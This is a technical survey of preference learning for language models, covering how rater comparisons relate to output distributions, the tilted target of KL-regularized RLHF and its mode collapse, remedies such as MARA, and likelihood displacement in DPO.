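Noise in the labels removes most of their benefit. When labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, each one adds only about 17 percent to the information in a pair from a bell curve, and the error again shrinks as 1/√n. In simulations, the estimator that used noisy labels did worse than the one that ignored them. For some families, even perfect labels are useless. In an exponential distribution, which is often used for waiting times, a shorter wait is more probable than a longer one whatever the average, so the labels can be predicted from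 the two waits alone.

In *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, Jourdan and Flammarion (2026) address that case by labeling each sample individually, as good if its density exceeds a fixed threshold and bad otherwise. The boundary between good and bad changes with the average wait, so these labels restore the 1/n rate, up to logarithmic factors. The paper also gives an example in which comparisons are more informative than good/bad labels, so neither kind of feedback is always better.

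All of this requires the label to come from the same distribution as the samples. A rater who picks the kinder or more accurate of two replies may use a standard that has little to do with how often people write such replies. Jourdan and colleagues do not claim their estimator applies directly to training language models.

### Choices as verdicts on quality

The Bradley–Terry model has origins in both the psychology of choice and the statistical rating of players. Statisticians use it to estimate players' strength from game results, treating each player's ability as fixed and each result as partly chance. A strong chess player wins more often, but the player's rating is not the share of all games they should play. Similarly, on the second interpretation of preference data, a reply's score estimates its quality, not how often a model should produce it.

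Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, build a theory on this basis, starting from how developers collect the data. A developer chooses a set of prompts and two sources of replies, which may be the same model, and raters supply the probability of preferring one reply to another. None of these is a sample from the distribution that the model should learn. Zhang and Ranganath therefore ask how such data could be used to judge a model, and set two conditions for a score that compares a model with a competitor.

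- Preference-consistency: if there is one prompt and each side always gives the same reply, the model's score must rise with the chance that raters prefer its reply.
- Prevalence-consistency: if a model behaves like one model 30 percent of the time and like another 70 percent of the time, its score must be 30 percent of the first model's score plus 70 percent of the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of competitors.

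They prove that the only scores meeting both conditions have the form

average of h(P(the model's reply is preferred to the competitor's))

where h is any increasing function and the average runs over prompts and over replies from both sides. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. To see why, note that any model is a mixture of models that each give one fixed reply. Prevalence-consistency makes the overall score an average over those simple cases, and preference-consistency determines the score in each of them.

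This kind of score does not reward matching a distribution. Suppose the competitor is p* from the earlier example, which produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rater follows the Luce rule. A model identical to p* wins half the time. A model that always answers A wins 58.6 percent of the time, counting identical replies as a tie. No other model does better, because a model's win rate is the average of its answers' win rates, weighted by how often it gives each answer. With the same rater and the same choices, the best model therefore produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 if the aim is to recover the implicit distribution, but always answers A if the aim is to win comparisons.

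This result depends heavily on prevalence-consistency, which requires the value of a varied model to equal the average value of its separate replies. That excludes any measure that rewards variety for its own sake, including the forward KL divergence and the collision probability. Zhang and Ranganath claim only that win rate is the one evaluation grounded in preference data alone. A developer who wants a model to keep producing several kinds of reply can still measure that, but has to get the desired frequencies from a source other than preference data.

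Which model is best can also depend on the competitor. If raters' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reply with the highest score is the best choice against every competitor. If their preferences run in a cycle, a model that beats one competitor may lose to another.

### Which interpretation fits human raters

The wording of the question favors the second interpretation for chat assistants. Mikkola and colleagues ask their expert which option is more probable, so it is reasonable to treat the answers as evidence of a distribution. But assistant developers usually ask which reply is better, and people may prefer a warm reply even if they would write a blunt one themselves.

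Reply length is evidence that raters don't choose texts in proportion to how often people write them. If they did, they would nearly always pick the shorter of two texts, because ten extra tokens with a probability of 0.1 each make a text ten billion times less probable. Dumoulin and colleagues note that real preference datasets instead lean slightly toward longer replies.

Even if the implicit distribution need not resemble human writing, hardly anyone would want an assistant to sample from the one the theorem gives. If raters care little about length, good replies of all lengths have similar scores, and the plain Luce rule gives each of them a similar probability. There are vastly more good long replies than good short ones, so nearly all of p* would lie on replies of the maximum permitted length. Length normalization avoids this problem, but it is chosen because the result looks sensible,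 and the raters' choices do not require it.

Human choices also depart from the Bradley–Terry formula, which both interpretations often use. As Zhang and Ranganath point out, the formula implies that if raters prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent, they must prefer A to C 77.8 percent of the time. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) cites psychological and economic studies in which people's judgments formed cycles, which the formula rules out, or changed from one occasion to the next. Raheja and Pochhi explain that cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. A rater might choose between two replies on accuracy and between two others on tone. Choices also depart from the formula when groups of raters disagree with each other.

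The formula also handles similar replies poorly. Suppose two replies are identical except that one contains a typo, and 95 percent of raters pick the clean version, so the odds are 19 to 1. If the clean version wins half its comparisons with an unrelated third reply, the formula predicts that the version with the typo will beat that reply only 5 percent of the time. But it would probably do almost as well as the clean one, because a typo hardly matters when two replies differ in substance. The Luce rule would likewise make the clean version 19 times as probable as its near-copy. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) looks for failures of Luce's axiom in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the replies of two anonymous models.

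These failures are evidence against the formula, but no set of comparisons can settle whether scores should be read as log-probabilities. For any scores r and any distribution p that gives every output some probability, setting f to 1 and g to r − log p in Dumoulin and colleagues' equation reproduces the raters' choices exactly. Comparisons can at best determine the scores. Converting scores to frequencies requires an assumption that only other evidence, such as samples of what people write, can test. The Luce rule is a reasonable assumption when a single expert is asked about probability, but the evidence on length makes it a poor one when raters are asked "which reply is better?" In that case, it is safer to read a preference rate as a win rate.

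### Replies that nobody compares

Under either interpretation, raters can only judge the replies they see. Suppose a model never produces reply C, so raters compare only A and B, and they choose A twice as often as B. Their choices fit probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C, but also 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97. C could be the best reply or the worst, and more comparisons between A and B would not show which.

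If the outputs fall into two groups that raters never compare with each other, the scores are meaningful within each group, but the gap between the groups is unknown. Dumoulin and colleagues' theorem rules this out by requiring that every pair of outputs can come up for comparison. Mikkola and colleagues state a similar condition for their flows, which is that the source of candidates must be able to produce any output the target distribution can. In the Bradley–Terry model a chain of comparisons is enough, because comparing A with B and B with C fixes the relation between A and C.

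As with written samples, rare replies cause nearly the same trouble as missing ones. Even in 32,768 pairs for one prompt, a reply the model gives one time in a million has a 94 percent chance of never appearing. Real datasets have far fewer comparisons per prompt, often only one.

A reward model can score replies that no rater has judged, but it has to extrapolate from the replies in its comparisons. Zhang and Ranganath describe how training on a fixed set of pairs can improve the training loss while reducing the win rate. This happens when the model gets better at ranking the recorded replies but moves probability toward bad replies outside the set.

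Preference training works surprisingly well given how many outputs are possible. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a model on 32,768 pairs of sentences, with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and up to 50 tokens per sentence. The pairs covered almost none of the possible sentences, yet training on them still shifted the lengths of the model's sentences. The researchers offer two possible explanations. The pretrained model may already limit its outputs to plausible language, which is a small part of the space, so far fewer comparisons are needed. Or the comparisons may be too few to recover the raters' distribution but enough to push the model in the right direction.

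Both explanations depend on the pretrained model to produce good candidates. Collecting new comparisons during training adds replies that the model has recently begun to produce, but not those it still never produces. Developers need another source for these, such as human writing or the outputs of other models. Olmo 3's preference data included outputs from other models.

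## The output distribution that RLHF aims for

RLHF determines how often each reply should appear, although the comparisons it learns from do not. Once a developer has a reward model, a reference model and a KL weight β, exactly one distribution over replies maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty. Training aims for that distribution, even if the developer never computes it.

Any variety in the target distribution comes from the KL penalty. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) first consider training without the penalty, where the best model always gives the highest-scoring reply. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability on the second-best reply would lower the average reward. Someone who wants a single good translation might not mind, but Korbak and colleagues point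 out that a full distribution also shows how certain a model is, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor.

### Deriving the target

Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives to a reply y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. RLHF maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

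J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence if the quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) added up to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into the tilted distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on the model, so by Gibbs' inequality the tilted distribution is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that the result is also known from research on control as statistical inference. DPO also starts from the formula for the tilted distribution.

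Suppose the reference model gives three replies the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 1 and 0. At β = 1, the first two probabilities grow by a factor of e, or 2.72, and the third stays the same. This gives 1.36, 0.82 and 0.20, and dividing by their sum, 2.37, gives a target of about 0.57, 0.34 and 0.08. The target distribution achieves J = 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the unchanged reference model. A model that always gives the first reply gets the full reward of 1, but subtracting its penalty of 0.69 leaves J = 0.31.

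### Matching a distribution that nobody wrote

Korbak and colleagues emphasize that the rewritten objective makes RLHF a form of distribution matching. Maximizing J is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the model to the tilted distribution. Trainers have no samples from this target but, unlike with human writing, they can calculate its probability for any reply from the reference model's probability and the reward model's score, apart from the constant Z, which training doesn't need.

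Korbak and colleagues describe the tilted distribution as the result of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the target is then the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text passing as inoffensive. A smaller β makes the test stricter. At β = 0.1, a text must in effect pass ten independent judges, so a text with a 90 percent chance of passing each one keeps 35 percent of its weight, and a text with a 50 percent chance keeps 0.1 percent.

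They also argue that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Maximizing reward alone ruins the model. A method that minimizes the forward divergence to a target distribution achieves results comparable to RLHF's, even though minimizing that divergence is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

The target need not resemble the output of any group of people. Suppose that the reference model answers the panicking speaker warmly 70 percent of the time, as people do, and that 70 percent of raters prefer the warm reply. If we treat all warm replies as one reply and all blunt ones as another, the tilt multiplies the reference model's odds of a warm reply by the raters' odds of preferring it raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the odds go from 7:3 to 49:9, and the target is warm 84 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, the target is blunt about once in 11,000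 replies. RLHF therefore moves the model away from the 70/30 distribution that these raters' choices imply under the Luce rule, even though the reference model already matches it.

### What β does to small differences

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine the target by comparing two replies at a time. Dividing one tilted probability by the other removes Z:

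π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The table applies this to the three replies, first with the original rewards and then with the second reward lowered to 0.9.

| β | Target with rewards 1, 1, 0 | Target with rewards 1, 0.9, 0 | Odds of first over second, rewards 1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57, 0.34, 0.08 | 0.59, 0.32, 0.09 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.625, 0.375, 0.00001 | 0.82, 0.18, 0.00001 | 4.5 |
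| 0.01 | 0.625, 0.375, almost 0 | 0.99997, 0.00003, almost 0 | 37,000 |

When the two good replies have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their odds stay at 5 : 3 whatever the value of β. Lowering β removes the bad reply without changing those odds. If the reference model had given one correct answer a thousandth of the probability of another, the target would keep that ratio.

When the rewards differ, the gap grows exponentially as β falls. A difference of 0.1 in Bradley–Terry scores means that only 52.5 percent of raters prefer the first reply. Raters' slight preference for familiar wording could produce a difference that small. At β = 0.01, it makes the second reply practically disappear. An error of 0.1 in the reward model would have the same effect on two replies that raters like equally.

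A reply that the reference model rarely gives can become more likely than a common one if its reward is higher and β is low enough. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated two good outputs with rewards of 0.75 and 1, the second about 6.7 times less probable under the reference model. The formula predicts equal probabilities at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the second output became the more likely one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. The β that makes two outputs equally likely varies from pair to pair, and may not exist for some pairs, so a single β generally cannot keep many good outputs equally likely.

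Researchers who want more variety sometimes reverse the penalty and use KL(reference ‖ model), since the forward divergence has a reputation for covering every mode. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the target to

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. Replies with equal rewards have equal denominators, so their odds again stay where the reference model put them. Unequal rewards do less damage. With rewards of 1 and 0.9 and β = 0.01, the odds of the first reply over the second are about 34 to 1 instead of 37,000 to 1. That is still a target in which one reply has 97 percent of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with the forward penalty does not, in general, minimize a forward divergence to any fixed target, so the usual intuition about covering modes does not carry over.

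### Raising the reward of rarer good answers

If the target is the problem, a developer can choose a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards before each update:

1. Choose a threshold above which a reply counts as good.
2. Among the good replies in the current batch, pick the one most probable under the reference model as the anchor, z.
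3. Give every good reply y the reward r(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)], and leave the other rewards alone.

The added term cancels the higher probability that the reference model gives the anchor, and replacing r(y) with r(z) removes the reward differences among replies that meet the threshold. If three replies have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the threshold is 0.9 and the first reply is the anchor, then at β = 0.1 the second reply's reward rises from 0.9 to 1.05, and the target becomes 50/50 between the first two replies. The developer has to accept that reward differences above the threshold no longer affect the target.

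The first test was deliberately simple. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, had to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up giving a single answer. With MARA, many runs learned the format while still producing 1s and 2s about equally often.

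In the second test, Qwen3-1.7B answered requests from real chat logs, and a learned reward model scored the answers. GX-Chen and colleagues compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that evaluate each sampled answer relative to others for the same prompt. They then drew ten answers to each test prompt, scored them with a different reward model, and estimated how many were distinct in substance.

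| Model | Reward on test prompts | Distinct answers out of 10 | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward version is clearly ahead of the ordinary algorithms. Neither version recovered the original spread in meaning, which the last column shows as the average distance between numerical representations of the answers. This is possibly because MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, so an idea that a model can phrase in a thousand good ways still gets far more probability than one it can phrase in only ten.

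The third test used a model that writes molecules as strings of characters. The reward favored molecules that bind to a target protein and can be synthesized. Within 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA raised the number of unique molecules scoring above 0.80 from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. These gains are modest compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 78 to 249). On the first task, a measure of how many structurally different groups the molecules covered fell from 67 to 59. MARA's benefit is therefore clearest where a task has a few equally good answers, as in the choice between 1 and 2.

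### When the model cannot reach the target

The formula for π* describes what a model would learn if it could represent any distribution. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) studies what happens when a model without that ability is trained to match π*, with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for all others, as in RLVR.

Without a penalty, every distribution over valid outputs is equally good, whether it repeats one answer or includes them all. With a penalty, as β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the fully valid distribution closest to the reference model. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. It is the reference model with its invalid outputs removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In the three-reply example, it gives the two valid replies probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. In principle, then, a small β gives perfect accuracy and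 preserves the reference model's variety among valid answers.

A limited model may be unable to represent the filtered model, and then the ranking of the alternatives matters. For two candidate models, the difference in J is

(difference in share of valid outputs) − β × (difference in KL from the reference)

As β shrinks, even a tiny advantage in validity outweighs any loss of variety. A language model can easily give valid answers almost all the time by repeating one it has memorized. Spreading probability over all the valid answers in the right proportions is much harder, because the choices at every token have to fit together.

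Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. Of the 27 possible sequences, the nine whose first and last tokens match are valid. The model picks each token based only on the preceding one, so it has no direct access to the first token when it picks the third. At β = 0.2, training put 97 percent of the probability on three sequences, each of which repeats a single token. At β = 0.1, one of those sequences had 97 percent, and at β = 0.01 it had 99.6 percent. The filtered model gives about 49 percent to the six valid sequences that don't repeat a single token, which had at most about 3 percent after training.

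Dymetman found a model of the same limited kind that was much closer to the filtered model, with a total variation distance of about 0.37, compared with 0.67 for the collapsed model. The limited model with the lowest forward divergence from the filtered model kept more variety, but only 39 percent of its sequences were valid, hardly better than the reference model's 35 percent. Dymetman presents collapse in limited models as a qualitative prediction and does not prove it in general. Even a model able to represent the filtered model collapsed when training began at a very small β, because the early updates pushed it toward a single answer. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β largely avoided this collapse.

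This makes the direction of the divergence matter, whereas a perfectly flexible model would reach the same target either way. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes lost variety in RLVR to reverse KL, and according to Dymetman, its alternatives improved both the accuracy of single answers and the chance that at least one of many is correct. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar diagnosis. Its method samples a group of answers, assigns each a share in proportion to exp(reward/α), where α is a constant, and adds a loss that pulls the model's relative probabilities toward those shares. On hard optimization puzzles such as route planning, the method scored 43.9 percent for solution quality, against 40.1 percent for GRPO. The shares do not depend on the reference model's probabilities, so two answers with equal rewards get equal shares. Because the method therefore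 changes the target as well as the divergence, its gains do not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues.

### Drift during training

In the task with 1s and 2s, most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the answer that the reference model favored. The tilted distribution cannot explain why the others settled on 2, because it would have kept the preference for 1. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes.

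They consider a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and improves its average reward by tiny steps, with no sampling noise. The advantage a of an outcome is its reward minus the current average reward. For any two outcomes i and j, they prove that

rate of change of log (pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability, because a model gets feedback on an outcome only as often as it produces that outcome. So if two outcomes are equally good and better than average, training makes the more common one increasingly likely relative to the other.

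In the three-reply example with rewards 1, 1 and 0, the average reward starts at 0.8 and both good replies have an advantage of 0.2. The first reply's term is 0.10 and the second's is 0.06, so the odds of the first over the second begin to grow from 1.67. Solving the equation for this case gives odds of 3 when the bad reply has fallen from 20 percent to 2 percent, and odds of 10 when it has fallen to 0.09 percent. The drift slows because the advantages shrink as the bad reply disappears. If every outcome had the same reward, all advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

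With a positive β, perfect training would end at the tilted distribution whatever path it took, so Sinha and colleagues are too pessimistic about that case when they call collapse inevitable under this objective and say that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward it. Their warning is fair for real training with a weak penalty, which pulls the model only slightly back toward the reference model.

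Their remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its probability, which they estimate from its frequency in a group of samples. An answer that appears in 8 of 16 samples has its reward doubled, and rarer answers gain more, up to a cap. Without a KL penalty, the resulting training equation has an equilibrium where outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. They tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have a known list of acceptable answers. Replacing ordinary GRPO with this method raised the share of acceptable answers that the model found from 16 to 44 percent for causal graphs, from 32 to 90 percent for three-dimensional block structures, and from 10 to 61 percent for logic programs.

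Those gains are much larger than MARA's in chat, though with only four samples per group the causal-graph score was 18 percent, barely above ordinary GRPO. The puzzles also suit the method because a program can check whether two answers are the same. Long chat replies almost never repeat word for word, so each would appear only once in its group and get the same correction. Before using the method for chat, a developer would need a way to sort replies into kinds.

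### From verifiable rewards to learned ones

Most of these experiments compute rewards with a program. Dymetman's analysis concerns valid and invalid outputs, and Sinha and colleagues tested only programmed rewards. The chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues is the only direct test here that uses a learned reward model.

The derivation is the same wherever r comes from. A checking program, a formula for molecules and a reward model fitted to raters' choices each give one number per output, and the algebra needs nothing else from them. Dymetman extends the small-β limit to any bounded reward that reaches its maximum. As β shrinks, the target approaches the reference model restricted to the top-scoring outputs.

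When a program checks the answers, many tie at a reward of exactly 1, so the main distortion in the target is the imbalance inherited from the reference model. A learned reward model gives almost every reply a slightly different score, so the main distortion comes from the exponential weighting of the reward. With such a model, as β approaches zero, the target usually concentrates on a single top-scoring text.

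The size of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since multiplying both by ten leaves the target unchanged. In the chat experiment, training raised the average reward from 10.9 to about 15, so gaps of a full point between replies are probably common. Even at β = 0.1, a one-point gap multiplies the odds of the higher-reward reply over the other by 22,000. Dymetman shows that the reference model matters as well. If invalid outputs get a reward of 0 and valid ones get 1, a target that produces valid outputs 90 percent of the time requires a β of 0.23 when the reference model produces them 10 percent of the time, and 0.45 when it produces them half the time.

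### Whether a positive β prevents collapse

The tilted distribution gives some probability to every reply that the reference model can produce, because exp(r/β) is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a generator trained with such a penalty "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". Korbak and colleagues also credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and variety.

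The ideal optimum gives a positive probability to every reply that the reference model can produce, but that probability can be too small to matter. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and β = 0.01, all three replies remain possible, yet a thousand samples have only a 3 percent chance of including the second. The effective number of choices falls from 2.6 in the reference model to 1.00005. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equal replies 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers now tend to use a small fixed β, and many RLVR recipes have no KL term, so the guarantee of a positive probability does not apply to them.

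Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so the model's outputs can be more varied than the target distribution. Earlier RLHF practice explicitly set how far the model should be from the reference when training stopped. The lecture describes a controller that raised β when the KL divergence from the reference exceeded a set budget, and lowered it when the divergence was below that budget.

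Either kind of limit prevents repeated wording much better than repeated content. A policy that always gives one exact reply y has a KL divergence of −log π_ref(y) from the reference model, which is 139 for a reply of 200 tokens that each have a probability of 0.5. If the reference model gives some kind of reply half the time, a policy that always gives that kind, with its wording as varied as before, has a KL divergence of only 0.69. At β = 0.01, the penalty for this is 0.007, so dropping every other kind of reply raises J if the favored kind scores 0.014 higher on average than the rest.

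## Training directly on preferred and rejected outputs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same target as RLHF, the tilted distribution, but needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* by using the formula for the tilted distribution in reverse. RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the model that is optimal for it. Any model is optimal for some reward, so DPO starts with a model, uses the formula to find that reward, and adjusts the model until the implied reward fits the raters' choices.

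### From the tilted distribution to a loss

Taking logarithms of π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But it is the same for all replies to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. With the model in training, π, in place of π*, the reward model's loss becomes

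loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

Rafailov and colleagues call β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] the implicit reward. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the tilt raised the first reply's probability from 0.5 to 0.572 and lowered the third's from 0.2 to 0.084. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.135 and −0.865, which differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

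Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any reward function, some model represents it in this form, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither the predicted choices nor the optimal model. DPO therefore applies maximum likelihood to the raters' preferences, using the language model itself in place of a separate reward model.

### What one update does

Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

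β × σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ log π(y) is the direction that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The bracket pushes the chosen reply up and the rejected reply down. The factor in front is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong verdict. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when both implicit rewards are zero. It falls to 0.12 once the chosen reply leads by 2 points, and is 0.88 if it trails by 2. When Rafailov and colleagues left the factor out, the language model could degenerate.

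If raters disagree about a pair, the updates favoring each reply eventually balance. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO makes a reply more likely when its true probability of being preferred exceeds the probability the model implies. Most datasets have only one verdict per pair, so no opposing update balances the first, and the implicit rewards of the two replies keep moving apart.

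In the original tests, DPO did at least as well as RLHF. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's outputs beat human-written summaries about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

### Why both probabilities can fall

The DPO loss depends on the two replies only through the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected replies a probability of 10 percent each. The table compares two models that training might produce.

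| | Chosen | Rejected | All other replies | Loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Model 1 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.10 |
| Model 2 | 5% | 0.5% | 94.5% | 0.10 |

Model 2 gives the preferred reply half as often as before, but has the same loss as Model 1. The loss uses logarithms of probabilities, so a model can also lower it with a small absolute cut in the rejected reply's probability. Cutting that probability from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent widens the gap as much as raising the preferred reply's from 5 percent to 50 percent. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that a model can keep lowering the loss by making the rejected reply less likely, whatever probability it gives the preferred reply.

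*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss does not retain the protection against Model 2 that one might expect from the RLHF objective's KL penalty, which applies to changes in every reply. The same derivation would produce the same loss if the penalty covered only the replies recorded in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, the best model gives every recorded reply, chosen or rejected, at most 37 percent of its reference probability, provided that some unrecorded reply has at least as high a reward. This condition nearly always holds when the dataset records two replies per prompt.

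Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the problem likelihood displacement, in which the loss improves while the average log-probability of the preferred outputs falls. They showed that it occurs even with a single prompt and one-token answers. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

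A simplified model with one dimension shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model scores each token by multiplying the token's position on a scale of disagreement by an internal number h, and that "Yes" is at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training has to lower h. Lowering h by 1 reduces the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. The preferred token, "No", gains relative to "Never", but the opposite answer, "Yes", gains most. Real models use thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same geometry applies. The features that two similar answers share cancel out of the update, and the remainder may point toward something unrelated to either.

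Displacement is often harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". Razin and colleagues also note that DPO generally improves instruction-following, so the lost probability must often go to acceptable replies. This is less likely in mathematics, where few answers are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning.

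In their most serious case, Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate pairs of replies to unsafe requests, then trained it to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. For over 70 percent of the prompts, both replies were already refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of another, and some of that probability shifted to compliant replies.

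### Where the lost probability goes

Several papers attribute the loss to what they call the squeezing effect. After two replies diverge, the rejected reply's next token appears in a context that the chosen reply never reaches, so training only pushes that token's probability down there. Suppose the possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the last one is the rejected token. In the simplest case, where training adjusts the three scores directly, pushing the rejected token down raises each other token's score in proportion to its probability. One step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. Because the rejected token started at only 0.01, most of the top token's gain came from the middle token, even though that token was not rejected.

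If the rejected token is instead the one at 0.90, the same step lowers it to 0.88 and raises the other two. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this difference to explain why DPO tends to work better on pairs the model has just generated, since a model usually assigns high probability to its own outputs. When fresh pairs are unavailable, the paper proposes extending the earlier training data to make the rejected outputs more probable before DPO begins. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead weakens the downward push once a rejected reply is already very unlikely.

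### Attempts to prevent displacement

Razin and colleagues favored filtering the training data. They scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of its two replies were. On a standard preference dataset, training on higher-scoring pairs made the probability of the preferred replies fall further, while the edit distance between the two replies did not predict the drop. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the collapse and raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term to the loss to keep up the preferred reply's probability also prevented the collapse but raised the refusal rate less.

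Pipano and colleagues changed the penalty in their method, SquaredPO. For a reply whose probability changes by a factor t, the KL penalty contributes a term t log t, which is lowest at t = 0.37, hence the 37 percent in their theorem. SquaredPO instead uses (log t)²/2, which is lowest when the probability doesn't change. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with each method. Under DPO, 99.63 percent of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in all three later passes, compared with 4.21 percent under SquaredPO. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won against the model before training.

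| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage from overtraining but hardly improved on the starting model. Chosen summaries still became somewhat less likely. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the penalty is necessary, but they do not prove that it is sufficient.

A model can lose other abilities even when preference training preserves the probability of the chosen replies. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about financial filings with DPO plus an SFT term. The chosen replies kept nearly their original probability, and more than 96 percent of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected replies came from making the rejected ones less likely. Across eight training runs, the model's accuracy at extracting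 details from filings was unchanged, but its accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 points. The preference pairs contained no sorting tasks and mostly rewarded long answers, whereas sorting requires only a label. Yuan ran no version without the SFT term, so the experiment can't show whether the term reduced the damage.

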